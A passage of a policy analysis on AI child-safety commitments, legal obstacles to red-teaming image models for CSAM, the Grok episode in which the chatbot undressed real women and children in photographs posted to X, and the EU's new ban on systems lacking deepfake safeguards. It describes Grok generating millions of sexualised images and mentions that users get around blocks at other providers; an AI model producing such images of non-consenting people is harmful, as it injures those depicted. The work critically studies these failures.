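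Mistral reported that it had checked 100% of its datasets. In a footnote, Thorn points out that the figure refers to a filter for nudity and other adult content. Such filters can miss CSAM because abuse images often differ from commercial pornography. They may be of poor quality, and the people who made them may have tried to hide where they were. Other exploitative pictures show a clothed child in a sexualised pose, so they contain no nudity to detect. Mistral removed all nudity without closer review to protect staff from seeing disturbing material. That is a good reason, and the filter probably removes a lot of CSAM. But the 100% figure means only that Mistral ran the filter on all its datasets. Mistral did not disclose how well the filter works, and Thorn's partial analysis of the company did not cover training data.

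A model can be dangerous even if its training data contains no CSAM. An image model trained on many pictures of otters and of bicycles can usually draw an otter riding a bicycle, although its training data included no such picture. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation, and much of these models' usefulness depends on it. For the same reason, a model trained on innocent pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine them. Thorn found that too few companies had a plan for this risk.

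In their survey answers, two companies described a step designed for this problem. Civitai lets users upload pictures to adapt a model, and if a set of pictures includes minors, it checks the set for adult sexual content. Metaphysic, which trains its own models, uses software to separate sexual content from depictions of children before training. It says its sexual-content detector is around 95% accurate but admits that its age-estimation tools generally perform worse. Its task is easier because its footage comes from film studios that guarantee it contains nothing illegal, and human moderators check every item. A developer that collects billions of pictures from the web can't get that guarantee or have people check every picture. Mistral's filter, which is meant to remove all nudity, should also help if it works, because it leaves the model with little sexual material to combine with anything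 else.

Specialised detection tools have since become easier to obtain. In November 2026 OpenAI offered vetted organisations a free classifier for CSAM, trained with NCMEC's help, which also estimates whether an image is AI-generated. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested it on pictures users had uploaded. It would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, so a flagged image is about twice as likely to contain abuse. At fal, one of the companies that tried the classifier early, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. That is a good rate for such material, but too low to report people to the police without a human check.

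### Testing for something nobody may make

American law restricts stress-testing for CSAM, as British law does. OpenAI explains that red-teaming a model with such material is illegal, even if the material is simulated. Meta told Thorn that federal law also forbids attempts to create it, even to test a safety system. Developers therefore test related behaviour, for instance by checking whether a model will write grooming messages or draw sexualised pictures that fall outside the legal definition of CSAM. These tests may show that a model refuses hostile requests, but they cannot fully show what it would produce if the refusal failed.

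Google reported the most testing. In 2024 it wrote more than 19,000 hostile prompts and assessed over 700,000 responses, "to the extent legally permissible". Anthropic tested every model, which was easier because none of them could generate images. OpenAI described red-teaming for image, video, audio and text models but gave Thorn no figures. Meta called its testing "highly effective" but also said that the law prevents it from testing fully. Both statements may be true, but nobody outside Meta can check how effective the testing is.

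Metaphysic had run only two trial exercises by April 2025, having focused on data instead. Thorn found no gap in Mistral's stress-testing, because Mistral had no image generator of its own to test. Mistral used one from Black Forest Labs, which had made no commitments to Thorn. In its assessment of hosting, Thorn noted that Mistral had not confirmed what protections Black Forest Labs had built into it. Mistral could therefore meet its testing commitment by using another company's image generator.

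Britain has started to remove the legal obstacle to testing. The UK government argued in a policy paper that developers cannot identify when safeguards fail unless someone is allowed to test them. Its Crime and Policing Bill already contained a power to authorise tests to investigate generators of child abuse images. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, proposed replacing this power with a wider defence that also covers tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page.

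The amendment gives testers a defence only if ministers make regulations for it and authorise the testers. It allows testing but does not require it, so a developer that would rather not know what its model can do may continue not to test it.

OpenAI asked US lawmakers for similar protection in its child-safety blueprint, *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026). It wants federal policymakers to protect good-faith red-teaming with images, in cooperation with the Department of Justice. It also wants states to create a safe harbour for safety research and red-teaming, which would shield companies from liability if they meet certain conditions.

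Under the British approach, ministers decide in advance who may test, so an offender cannot easily claim afterwards to have been doing research. But this may exclude independent researchers and small companies that ministers overlook. A good-faith rule would cover more people, but courts would have to judge motives after someone had already made the images. Before either country could set a legal minimum that required developers to test image models thoroughly for CSAM, it would have to make those tests legal.

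### Marking pictures so that police can sort them

Police who find an abuse image need to know whether a real child is in danger. Realistic AI images make this harder to tell, so investigators may spend time looking for a victim who does not exist, delaying help for a real one. The companies therefore promised provenance marking that would survive "adversarial misuse", meaning deliberate attempts to defeat it.

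Google requires its applications that generate pictures, video or sound to use a robust method such as SynthID, its invisible watermark. Meta launched its Imagine image generator with metadata and both visible and invisible watermarks, but concedes that people may be able to remove the invisible ones. OpenAI uses C2PA metadata and an internal tool that helps it recognise its own pictures. Metaphysic also uses C2PA, while Civitai and Invoke use their own metadata. All three smaller companies reported that 100% of their output or models had provenance built in.

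That figure is less impressive than it looks, because metadata is stored alongside the picture rather than in it. It is lost whenever software copies only the picture, even if nobody means to deceive. Thorn found that none of the four companies it analysed had assessed and improved its marking with deliberate removal in mind. Invoke argues that an average user would find its metadata relatively difficult to remove, but this does not show that the people police are looking for would find it difficult.

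Thorn found that adoption of provenance marking among open-source releases was "nearly zero", so an investigator can infer very little from a missing mark. Thorn also asks companies and hotlines to state in their reports, when they know, whether an image is AI-generated, altered or untouched. That would help even when the image's mark is gone.

### Hosting sites, open weights and agents

Civitai gave Thorn a detailed account of why a hosting site might fall behind. It scans models' descriptions, tags and sample pictures and relies on users to report what the scans miss, but it does not test models for the ability to produce CSAM before putting them online. By April 2025 it had removed 282 models after discovering that they could produce abusive material, and had restored 15 of them with safeguards. A user who reports a model must supply evidence that this particular model produced the abusive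 picture, and few people who come across such a picture by chance will have it.

Civitai also still hosted models it knew could produce CSAM. One was a base model that, as of November 2024, was the most popular among offenders on dark-web sites devoted to child abuse. Civitai had treated one series of these models with a technique for erasing this capability and was testing whether it could extend the technique to the others.

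One reason is cost. Civitai told Thorn that over the year it had spent about a quarter of its development time and nearly 20% of its payroll on moderation tools, and that it lacked the hardware to test every model automatically. It hoped to launch a trial system later in 2025. Another reason is the law, since a host that properly tested every upload would produce illegal images in bulk.

Developers of open-weight models cannot see how people use their models. Invoke offers both a hosted service and free open-source software, but it can count abusive prompts and attempts to upload abusive models only on the hosted service. Mistral relies on users to report problems with its open models. Meta's licence forbids exploiting children, and Meta publishes free filters that others can install, but neither measure does much to stop someone who ignores the licence and runs the model without the filters.

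Thorn argues that open models should carry the same protections as closed ones, such as clean training data, reporting channels and documented tests. Developers can put all of these in place before or at release, so openness is a weak reason to omit them. There is a stronger case for exempting open models from monitoring, because it requires a service that the developer controls.

Thorn saw no meaningful safeguards against the misuse of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, or of models that write code. Its concerns include people using them to build nudify services or automate sexual extortion. Filters designed for sexual text and pictures are poorly suited to catching this misuse, because much of the work involved is ordinary programming. Mistral's list of gaps includes a lack of policies on agents and code and a lack of checks on the data that customers upload to adapt its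 models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may have fewer of these gaps, or they may have the same ones but not have listed them.

### What the companies' figures can show

Anthropic told Thorn that it had detected 859 instances of CSAM in user uploads and had reported all of them to NCMEC. Google found more than 600 instances in prompts to its generative products in 2024. Civitai counted 338,292 prompts seeking exploitative material and 191 abuse images that its hosted models had produced. Meta and OpenAI gave no comparable figures in their survey answers. These totals are weak evidence of which product is safer without the number of users or the share of abuse that each system misses.

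Mistral reported a total of zero, having found no CSAM among uploads and no AI-generated CSAM, but it had no system for detecting abusive material in its models' output. It had once used Thorn's hash-matching service to check uploads, then switched to relying on its own classifiers. A company that searches thoroughly will usually report more abuse than one that doesn't, so publishing such counts without context rewards companies for searching less.

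Even one company's trend can be hard to read from the quarterly reports. Thorn (2025) recorded 73 abusive prompts at Invoke by October 2024 and 2,822 by January 2025. Between those dates, Invoke replaced an outside monitoring tool with its own, so the increase may reflect better detection, more abuse or both. By April 2025 the total had reached 3,302, and Invoke reported that violations had fallen in the latest quarter.

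Some of the companies' statements are hard to reconcile. In October 2024 Civitai reported that it had stopped over 400 attempts to upload models optimised for producing CSAM. In the annual report its total since joining the commitments was 380, though a running total should not go down. Civitai may have corrected an error or changed its definition, and an audit would have established which. OpenAI told Thorn in the annual report that it had joined Lantern, a programme through which technology companies exchange warnings about predatory accounts. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI announced in November 2026, more than a year later, that it had begun to participate. Joining and participating may be separate stages, but a reader of the annual report would not have expected such a long gap between them.

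The blocked prompts and deleted models show that safeguards were running, and Civitai's removals probably made some abusive tools harder to find. But no one measured whether children suffered less abuse, so the year's results are too weak to support Thorn's conclusion that safety by design is effective when companies apply it rigorously.

The lists of gaps are more useful than the totals because readers can follow them over time. Public reporting led to some changes, but other gaps remained. In July 2024 Thorn noted that Civitai did not assess the output of its generators, and by January 2025 Civitai had introduced a system to do so. Every report from July 2024 to April 2025 listed its lack of pre-hosting tests. Metaphysic reported no additional progress in October 2024, when it was busy raising funds, or in January 2025.

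The latest progress report on Thorn's list is from October 2025. A second annual report on the same timetable would have been due in October 2026. Thorn now says the annual cycle is for companies "who choose to participate", although every signatory originally agreed to report its progress regularly. If the reports have stopped, the public has lost its only regular comparison of these companies on child safety.

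Mistral told Thorn that it was awaiting the final details of the EU AI Act before settling its approach to red-teaming, provenance marking and the child-safety section of its model cards. It had promised all three in 2024 without mentioning the Act. Supporters of a legal minimum can point out that Mistral seems to have given more attention to the law than to its promise. Opponents can reply that the unfinished law gave Mistral a reason to delay work it could have started at once.

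### OpenAI's child-safety blueprint

OpenAI's blueprint of April 2026 has three parts, and only the first proposes changes to state and federal law. OpenAI wants every state to make clear that its ban on CSAM covers AI-generated and digitally altered images. This is a modest request, since 45 states had such laws by August 2025, according to the blueprint.

It also wants states to punish attempts, including deliberate requests that a safeguard blocks. Prosecutors could then act against people who keep testing a filter until something gets through. A filter's mistakes would also do more harm, because a misread passage from a novelist or an abuse survivor could lead to a criminal investigation. OpenAI recommends human review before companies escalate or report such cases, which would reduce that danger.

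The proposed safe harbour would protect companies that detect and report abuse, preserve evidence or do safety research in good faith. It would not cover negligent or reckless conduct. A sound argument for it is that a company that fears prosecution for handling illegal images may search for them less.

The other two parts are "best practices". One covers the quality of reports to NCMEC and suggests, for example, combining all the files from one offender into a single report. The other covers safety by design and recommends that companies detect attempts at abuse, refuse them, have people review serious cases, label suspected AI material consistently and keep adapting. None of these five deals with cleaning training data, testing a model before release or marking the images it generates, all of which OpenAI had promised Thorn two years earlier.

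In its blueprint, OpenAI asks lawmakers to impose new liability on users and reduce liability for companies that act in good faith, while developers remain free to ignore the best practices. The EU, by contrast, has chosen to ban AI systems that lack safeguards against sexual deepfakes. OpenAI says that nothing in its proposals should weaken existing legal obligations. A defender could add that methods of abuse change quickly, so a detailed law might tie companies to outdated tools. This is a stronger argument against naming particular tools in a statute than against requiring some form of testing and leaving the method open.

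OpenAI introduced the blueprint with praise from NCMEC and two state attorneys general, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah. Jackson and Brown welcomed its layered approach but cautioned that the strength of a voluntary framework depends on how specific its commitments are and how willing the industry is to answer for them. By that test the blueprint is weak, because it contains no targets, dates or outside checks. Jackson and Brown co-chair the AI task force of the Attorney General Alliance, and OpenAI is its industry co-chair, so the caution came from people on good terms with the company.

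Fairplay, an American non-profit that campaigns against commercial exploitation of children, was harsher. In Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), its director, Josh Golin, called the proposals "half-measures" meant to quiet public anger. He listed harms the blueprint leaves out, including emotional attachment to chatbots, sexual roleplay with minors and suicide. He also urged OpenAI to stop obstructing state bills that would hold it accountable.

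The charge of omission is partly unfair, because the blueprint is about sexual exploitation and OpenAI had already published separate proposals on teenagers' use of AI. Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025) described those proposals as an attempt to get ahead of criticism. In May 2026 OpenAI also endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill. In Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI’s Endorsement of KOSA* (2026), Golin took the endorsement as a sign of the bill's momentum, though he thought parents and advocates deserved more attention than technology companies.

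OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, presents the free classifier, guidance for developers and support for investigators as building on its blueprint. ChatGPT now interrupts attempts to find abusive material, points the user towards help and suspends access for 24 hours, with longer restrictions for repeat offences. These are real safeguards, and no law appears to have forced OpenAI to introduce them. But Golin's point about accountability still stands, because OpenAI can withdraw a warning or a free tool whenever it likes, and its rivals need not copy either.

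### The draft IEEE standard

Thorn had meanwhile been seeking consistency through a more formal process. In 2024 it led the creation of a working group at the IEEE, the engineering association that develops the technical standards for Wi-Fi, to turn the child-safety principles into an international document. IEEE lists Michael Simpson, co-author of Thorn's annual report, as the group's chair. In September 2025 the group voted to send its draft to ballot, where a wider body of reviewers votes on the text.

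The draft does not appear to have completed that process. IEEE's *Enabling Trustworthy Digital Experiences for Children* still lists it as project P3462, with no year of approval. That page is undated, but it gives 2026 as the year of another document.

If the IEEE approves it, P3462 will be a "recommended practice", a document made up mostly of recommendations, with few requirements. Companies would remain free to ignore it. It could still make safety measures "measurable and auditable", which Thorn wants standards to do and the 2024 commitments did not. An auditor cannot usefully check whether a company has "considered" watermarking, but can check whether a defined test followed a written procedure. A legislature could also refer to the document in a law instead of writing the technical details itself.

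## Grok's sexualised images of real people, 2025–26

xAI had made none of the promises to Thorn when people began using its chatbot, Grok, to undress strangers in photographs. Elon Musk's company also owned X, the social network formerly called Twitter, where the pictures spread. One group of companies thus controlled the model, the product and the place of publication, and had no outside deployer or hosting site to blame. xAI has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), a subsidiary of Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

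### The first two weeks

xAI opened Grok's image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (2026). Grok has a public account on X. A user could ask that account to alter somebody's photograph, and the result appeared on X for everyone to see. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Between that day and 8 January the account posted more than 4.4 million images, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported for the New York Times in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Many users were asking it to remove the clothes of women and children.

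By 3 January the Grok account had posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). Grok itself generates posts for that account, so this is poor evidence of what anyone at xAI had decided. Three days later X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the site's history and did not mention the images.

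On 8 January (9 January in some accounts) X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of pictures fell sharply, so the limit helped. But it did not cover Grok's own app and website, and non-subscribers could still edit images, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). Virginia argues that charging for the feature "simply made that generation profitable".

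On 14 January, X went further and said that nobody could now use Grok's account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. xAI also announced a block on such pictures in "jurisdictions where it's illegal", without naming them, according to Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over*. By then, Malaysia and Indonesia had temporarily banned Grok.

A geographic block depends on where the user is, so it does little to protect a woman in Britain if somebody in another country alters her photograph. xAI promised the block only where a law already prohibited the pictures, which is fairly good evidence that legal bans influence the company. The earlier limit to paying users is weaker evidence, because it followed a week of bad publicity as well as pressure from governments.

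The new restrictions were incomplete. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced some similar pictures. They also found that people could still make sexual images in private on the app and website. Reuters found that Grok generated sexualised images of people even when users said those people did not consent, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

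### Two estimates of the scale

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, separately estimated how many of the pictures on X were sexualised.

| | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images posted | 4.4 million, 31 December to 8 January | 4.6 million, 29 December to 8 January |
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 |
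| Method | Two AI models, with a manual check of some results | AI-assisted analysis |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | 3.0 million, about 23,000 of them of children |

CCDH estimated the figure for children at 23,338 by scaling up from 101 pictures in its sample, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Because that count is so small, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Errors in judging age could widen that range, because neither software nor people can reliably tell from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19.

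CCDH counted a picture as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothes such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. That definition fits the trend, which largely involved bikinis, but it would also include Musk's picture of himself. Neither study measured consent. Some of the three million pictures may show people who asked for them, or people who do not exist.

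Others have also repeated the number with more certainty than CCDH's estimate supports. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images. CCDH's figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and it covers sexualised pictures that appear to show children. Some of those, such as a picture of a child in swimwear, may fall outside the legal definition of CSAM.

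In another respect both totals are too low, because they include only what Grok's account posted publicly. Nobody outside the company can count the pictures people made in the app or on the website.

CCDH is also an opponent of Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending in January 2026. The Times got its total from a separate analytics company and used its own method, so its estimate of 1.8 million is useful support. TechSpot reported that a third count, by the researcher Genevieve Oh, put the sexualised share at 85%, but it covered only 24 hours.

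For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Those videos were probably more explicit than most of Grok's pictures, so the comparison is better evidence of how easy Grok made the practice than of the harm to each victim.

### Where the design failed

The trouble began when xAI promoted Grok as more permissive than other chatbots. Virginia's complaint quotes marketing that Grok would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", and in August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content. A permissive chatbot for adults need not hurt anyone, but xAI made the mistake of giving this one a tool for editing photographs of real people. The misuse was easy to foresee, since nudify services already existed and the companies that signed Thorn's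 commitments had promised in 2024 to remove them from their platforms.

xAI also seems to have had very few people whose job was to foresee it. Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents that Vergnolle cites from press reports. Vergnolle sets this against an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. The staffing figure comes from journalists and no court has tested it, but if it is roughly right, the team could not have done much testing before a launch of this size.

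Virginia's complaint also cites Grok's published system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. These told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is under age. Virginia still has to prove that this wording contributed to the images. The wording may have had an innocent purpose, since developers do try to stop chatbots from refusing harmless requests. In an image editor, however, a wrong assumption about age can harm a child. A separate lawsuit alleges that xAI trained Grok on CSAM.

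Grok's default settings did not protect the people most at risk. The person in the photograph was often not the one using Grok, so an age limit or content setting on the user's account would not have protected her. The attorneys general of 35 US states, territories and the District of Columbia asked xAI to let every X user control whether Grok can edit their content, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*. If this control had been on by default, Grok would have refused to alter a stranger's picture without her consent.

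This case stood out mainly because Grok was linked to a public feed. A typical nudify app gives the picture to the person who asked for it, who then decides whether to share it. Grok's account published the picture at once, and every post also showed other users what the tool could do. The US lawyer Carrie Goldberg, who represents victims of online harassment, told Reuters that this "frictionless publishing capability" let deepfakes spread at scale.

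The company was slow to correct the problem, given that it could have switched off editing while it worked on a better filter. It took eight days from Musk's post to limit non-paying users and another six to impose the wider restrictions.

Musk at first laughed off the trend, according to Reuters. X then put the responsibility on users, saying anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. Rankin reports that SpaceXSI responded similarly to Virginia and Oregon in November 2026. It called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and wanted those people prosecuted.

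The company is right that the users were at fault, and many may have committed crimes. But Conger and colleagues and Vergnolle both describe ordinary users who typed simple requests and got what they asked for, on a scale the company could see on its own website. This differs from the company's answer, which suggests that a few determined people defeated a working safeguard.

It is harder to judge whether rival tools would have done the same. The 35 attorneys general accepted that other AI platforms have similar problems but thought that Grok "merits special attention", according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. Virginia claims that most major developers had designed their products to prevent such images. A fair comparison would put identical requests to each company's tool on the same day. The figures in OpenAI's system card are not a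 substitute, because OpenAI chose the prompts and was testing a later product. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers cited the images when they gave xAI a failing grade on current harms, but they were grading the company's record and did not run such a test. Even if a rival's model had complied with the requests as readily, it would not have posted the images to a social network, as Grok did.

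### The gap in the UK's Online Safety Act

Since March 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required social networks such as X to assess the risk of illegal content on their services and take proportionate steps to prevent it. Ofcom, the regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened an investigation a week later. It is examining whether X did enough to assess the risk of these images, limit their spread and take them down.

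The Act does much less to regulate the making of images. It covers services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained that a chatbot falls entirely outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search the web, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when a chatbot is covered, the Act generally does not apply to images the chatbot creates without searching the web. The exceptions are images that users can share with each other on the service and pornographic images, which the provider must keep behind an age check.

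Ofcom's power to investigate a fake picture therefore depended on which service was involved. If Grok's account posted the picture on X, Ofcom could ask whether X had assessed and reduced the risk, but it could not investigate the creation of a picture in the standalone Grok service, even if the picture was illegal. Digital Policy Alert (2026) summarises this as a finding that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction. That is slightly overstated, because Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography.

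Criminal law covered some of the gap. Possessing sexual images of children was already a crime, whether or not they were artificial, and so was sharing an intimate image of anyone without consent. From 6 February it was also illegal to create such an image or ask for one. These offences let the police pursue the person who typed the request, but they do not require a developer to test its image editor.

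Data-protection law came closer to doing that, because it let a British regulator examine the design of the standalone service, which the law written for online safety did not. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law in Britain, opened an investigation of both X and xAI on 3 February. The investigation covers Grok's development and deployment, and whether the companies had appropriate safeguards against harmful images made from personal data.

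Ofcom's case has moved slowly. Its researchers planned to test X and Grok with their own accounts and devices in February and March. In October it narrowed the investigation to illegal content, making no finding on X's duties to protect children from harmful content. It had discovered that some accounts without age verification could still reach pornography on X, and X fixed this at once. But Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) notes that the fault was not directly connected to the reports about Grok.

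The case remains open, and Ofcom has promised another update before the end of the year. It would have to issue a provisional notice and hear X's reply before it could impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Part of the delay comes from following a fair procedure, and Ofcom warned early on that such cases typically take months, but any penalty will come long after the images of real people have spread.

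Ofcom has been adding to platforms' duties. In September, Ofcom (2026) told technology companies they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Those measures also deal with spread, so they do not cover a chatbot that makes a picture for one person.

### X's European risk reports

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer to requiring safety by design, because it makes very large platforms look for risks in advance. X must identify the serious risks its service creates, reduce them and report on them every year. It must also send the European Commission a separate report before deploying a feature with a critical effect on those risks. The Commission opened an investigation on 26 January into whether X met either duty for Grok, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems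 under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

Vergnolle read X's three annual reports and found that none mentions or assesses Grok as a risk. On child protection, the reports deal mainly with age checks and minors' access to X. In one, X acknowledges that CSAM is a "highly adversarial area" but still classes its spread as a "low risk item".

Vergnolle examined how the companies and their products fit together and concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a system related to it, which the DSA also covers. Vergnolle therefore rejects an argument X could make, that Grok's risks do not belong in a report on X because Grok is a separate service with its own developer. Vergnolle's reading seems right at least for the account that answers people in public on X. The standalone app is less clear, and the Commission has yet to rule on any of this.

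If Vergnolle is right, the DSA failed in much the same way as the voluntary reports to Thorn, because the company decided what to write about. Under the DSA, though, the Commission can investigate the omission and punish it. It had not done so by 3 December, more than ten months after opening the case, and Vergnolle notes that the US government is pressing the EU to enforce the DSA less.

Vergnolle therefore doubts that Europe needed new rules more than it needed to enforce the old ones. That doubt is reasonable for X, but the DSA's duty to assess such risks binds only very large services. According to experts who spoke to Reuters, the EU's AI Act in January 2026 covered nude images of adults only through its transparency rules for deepfakes. A small nudify app could have avoided both. The EU's ban on AI systems without safeguards against such images, which took effect this December, is aimed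 at that gap.

### American cases under consumer law

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January 2026. Two days later he demanded that the company stop the creation and distribution of the images, which he said broke both criminal and civil law, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). Reuters reported in *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) that in February his office was still investigating and was building a programme to hold AI companies to account. Bonta does not appear to have sued xAI or settled with it since.

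A class action filed in California on 23 January alleges that xAI knew of the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). In March the city of Baltimore sued X, xAI and SpaceX under its consumer protection ordinance, as its *Complaint* (2026) sets out. Virginia and Oregon, which had both joined the letter from the 35 attorneys general, brought their own cases on 23 November.

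These two states also rely on consumer protection law. Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented their safeguards. It calls X's January statements about the new restrictions "false, deceptive or misleading", because people could still make such images through the app and website. Its complaint draws heavily on press investigations, so the case may depend on what the companies have to disclose in court.

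A deception claim is a limited substitute for a safety rule because it depends on what a company told the public about its safeguards. A company that promises nothing is harder to sue for deception than one that promises a filter and builds a bad one. Virginia also complains about the design itself. It wants the court to order the companies to stop breaking the law, give up any profits from the violations, and pay $2,500 for each wilful violation. The total penalty will depend on whether the court counts the few misleading statements or something closer to the number of pictures.

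## The EU ban on AI systems without safeguards against sexual deepfakes

Since 2 December 2026, companies that offer image generators in the EU have had to build in protection against sexual deepfakes of real people. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added this rule to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the AI practices that the EU prohibits.

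The Omnibus began as a plan to make the AI Act easier to comply with, and the Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each added a version in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Grok's pictures had spread across X two months earlier. The final vote was 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. This is a poor measure of support for the ban alone, because members voted on the whole package.

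### What the ban covers

Article 5 contains two new prohibitions. The first covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without the person's explicit consent. The second covers CSAM, as defined in a 2011 EU directive.

The first prohibition is narrower than the public debate suggested. "Intimate parts" means the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. A realistic picture of somebody partly undressed falls outside the ban if those parts are covered, and so does a cartoon. Many of the Grok pictures that helped prompt the ban showed people in bikinis, so it would not have covered them.

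In the AI Act, a "provider" is whoever puts an AI system on the market under their own name, whether they trained the model or built an app on somebody else's. A "deployer" is a professional user, such as a marketing agency that edits photographs with such an app.

### The tests for providers and professional users

A provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. Filters and reporting buttons are then no defence.

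For any other system, a regulator must establish that the prohibited output is reasonably foreseeable from the system's design, training or features, and that it is reproducible, so one picture that nobody can obtain again is not enough. The regulator must also establish that users can get the output "without requiring significant technical modification" and that the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent it, taking foreseeable misuse into account.

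Under the regulation's preamble, adequate safeguards should match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. The article itself is stricter, since it requires reliable prevention and does not mention reduction. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but cannot override it, so the difference may matter in a close case. The word "demonstrably" also matters, because a provider that has never tested its filters will have little evidence to show a regulator.

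The safeguards must also correct misuse that the provider has observed or that others have reported, so good filters at launch are not enough. If the duty covered only observed misuse, a company could avoid it by monitoring less. The regulation sets no deadline for the correction. xAI took two weeks in January to impose its wider restrictions on Grok's account, and a regulator would have to decide whether that was quick enough.

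Professional users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. An agency that edits holiday photographs with a badly protected app does not break the ban, even if the app produces a nude by accident. The Act does not regulate purely personal use, so a man who makes a fake nude of his neighbour at home is a matter for national criminal law.

None of these tests requires a specific technique. The preamble says that safeguards "could include" data cleaning, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, abuse detection and a way for people to report material. Like Thorn's principles, these measures cover most of a model's life cycle, but the provider chooses which to combine. The preamble also says that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical capability, so a developer may build and study a model that can generate nudes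 but must add safeguards before selling it. This makes safety by design a condition of sale, even for companies that have made no voluntary commitment to it.

Developers may find it hard to prove that their safeguards against CSAM work, because testing for it can itself be a crime. The ban makes an exception where national law provides a "without right" defence, and the preamble extends this to red-teaming that checks compliance. Radel-Cormann (2026), in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, explains that the term lets member states provide a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes, but it does not oblige them to. A developer could therefore have to show that its model reliably avoids CSAM in a country where it has no clear right to test for it.

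### Three invented products

Reveal is an app that turns a photograph of a clothed woman into a nude. Its website advertises this use, so the app is banned under the purpose test. Adding a box for users to tick if the woman has agreed would not make it legal, because consent has to come from the woman herself, and the preamble expects the provider to have a reliable way of collecting and demonstrating it. Relabelling Reveal as a fashion tool would not help either, because the nudes would still be foreseeable and the app would still have no safeguards. An app that verified the identity and consent of everyone depicted could be legal, although the regulation does not define how much proof is enough.

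Easel, the invented image app, originally refused to edit clothing in uploaded photographs. Suppose its developer drops that limit and relies on filters, and its testers find that one hostile request in 200 still produces a nude of a real person. Easel is not made to produce such pictures, so whether the ban applies depends on the other tests. The misuse is plainly foreseeable after Grok. It is reproducible if the same kind of request keeps working, but less clearly so if the failures look random. Even with random failures, 10,000 hostile requests would produce about 50 such pictures.

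The regulation does not specify whether one in 200 is acceptable. Easel's developer has a good case if the best rival tools do no better, but a poor one if they let through only one in 2,000. The standard cannot be perfection, because hardly any image tool could then stay on the market. OpenAI and Google block requests for nudes of real people, but users can get around the blocks (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). Matching rival tools is not a complete defence, because the safeguards must also demonstrably work. If a school reports that pupils are making nudes of a classmate with Easel and the developer does nothing for months, having had adequate filters at launch will not be a sufficient defence.

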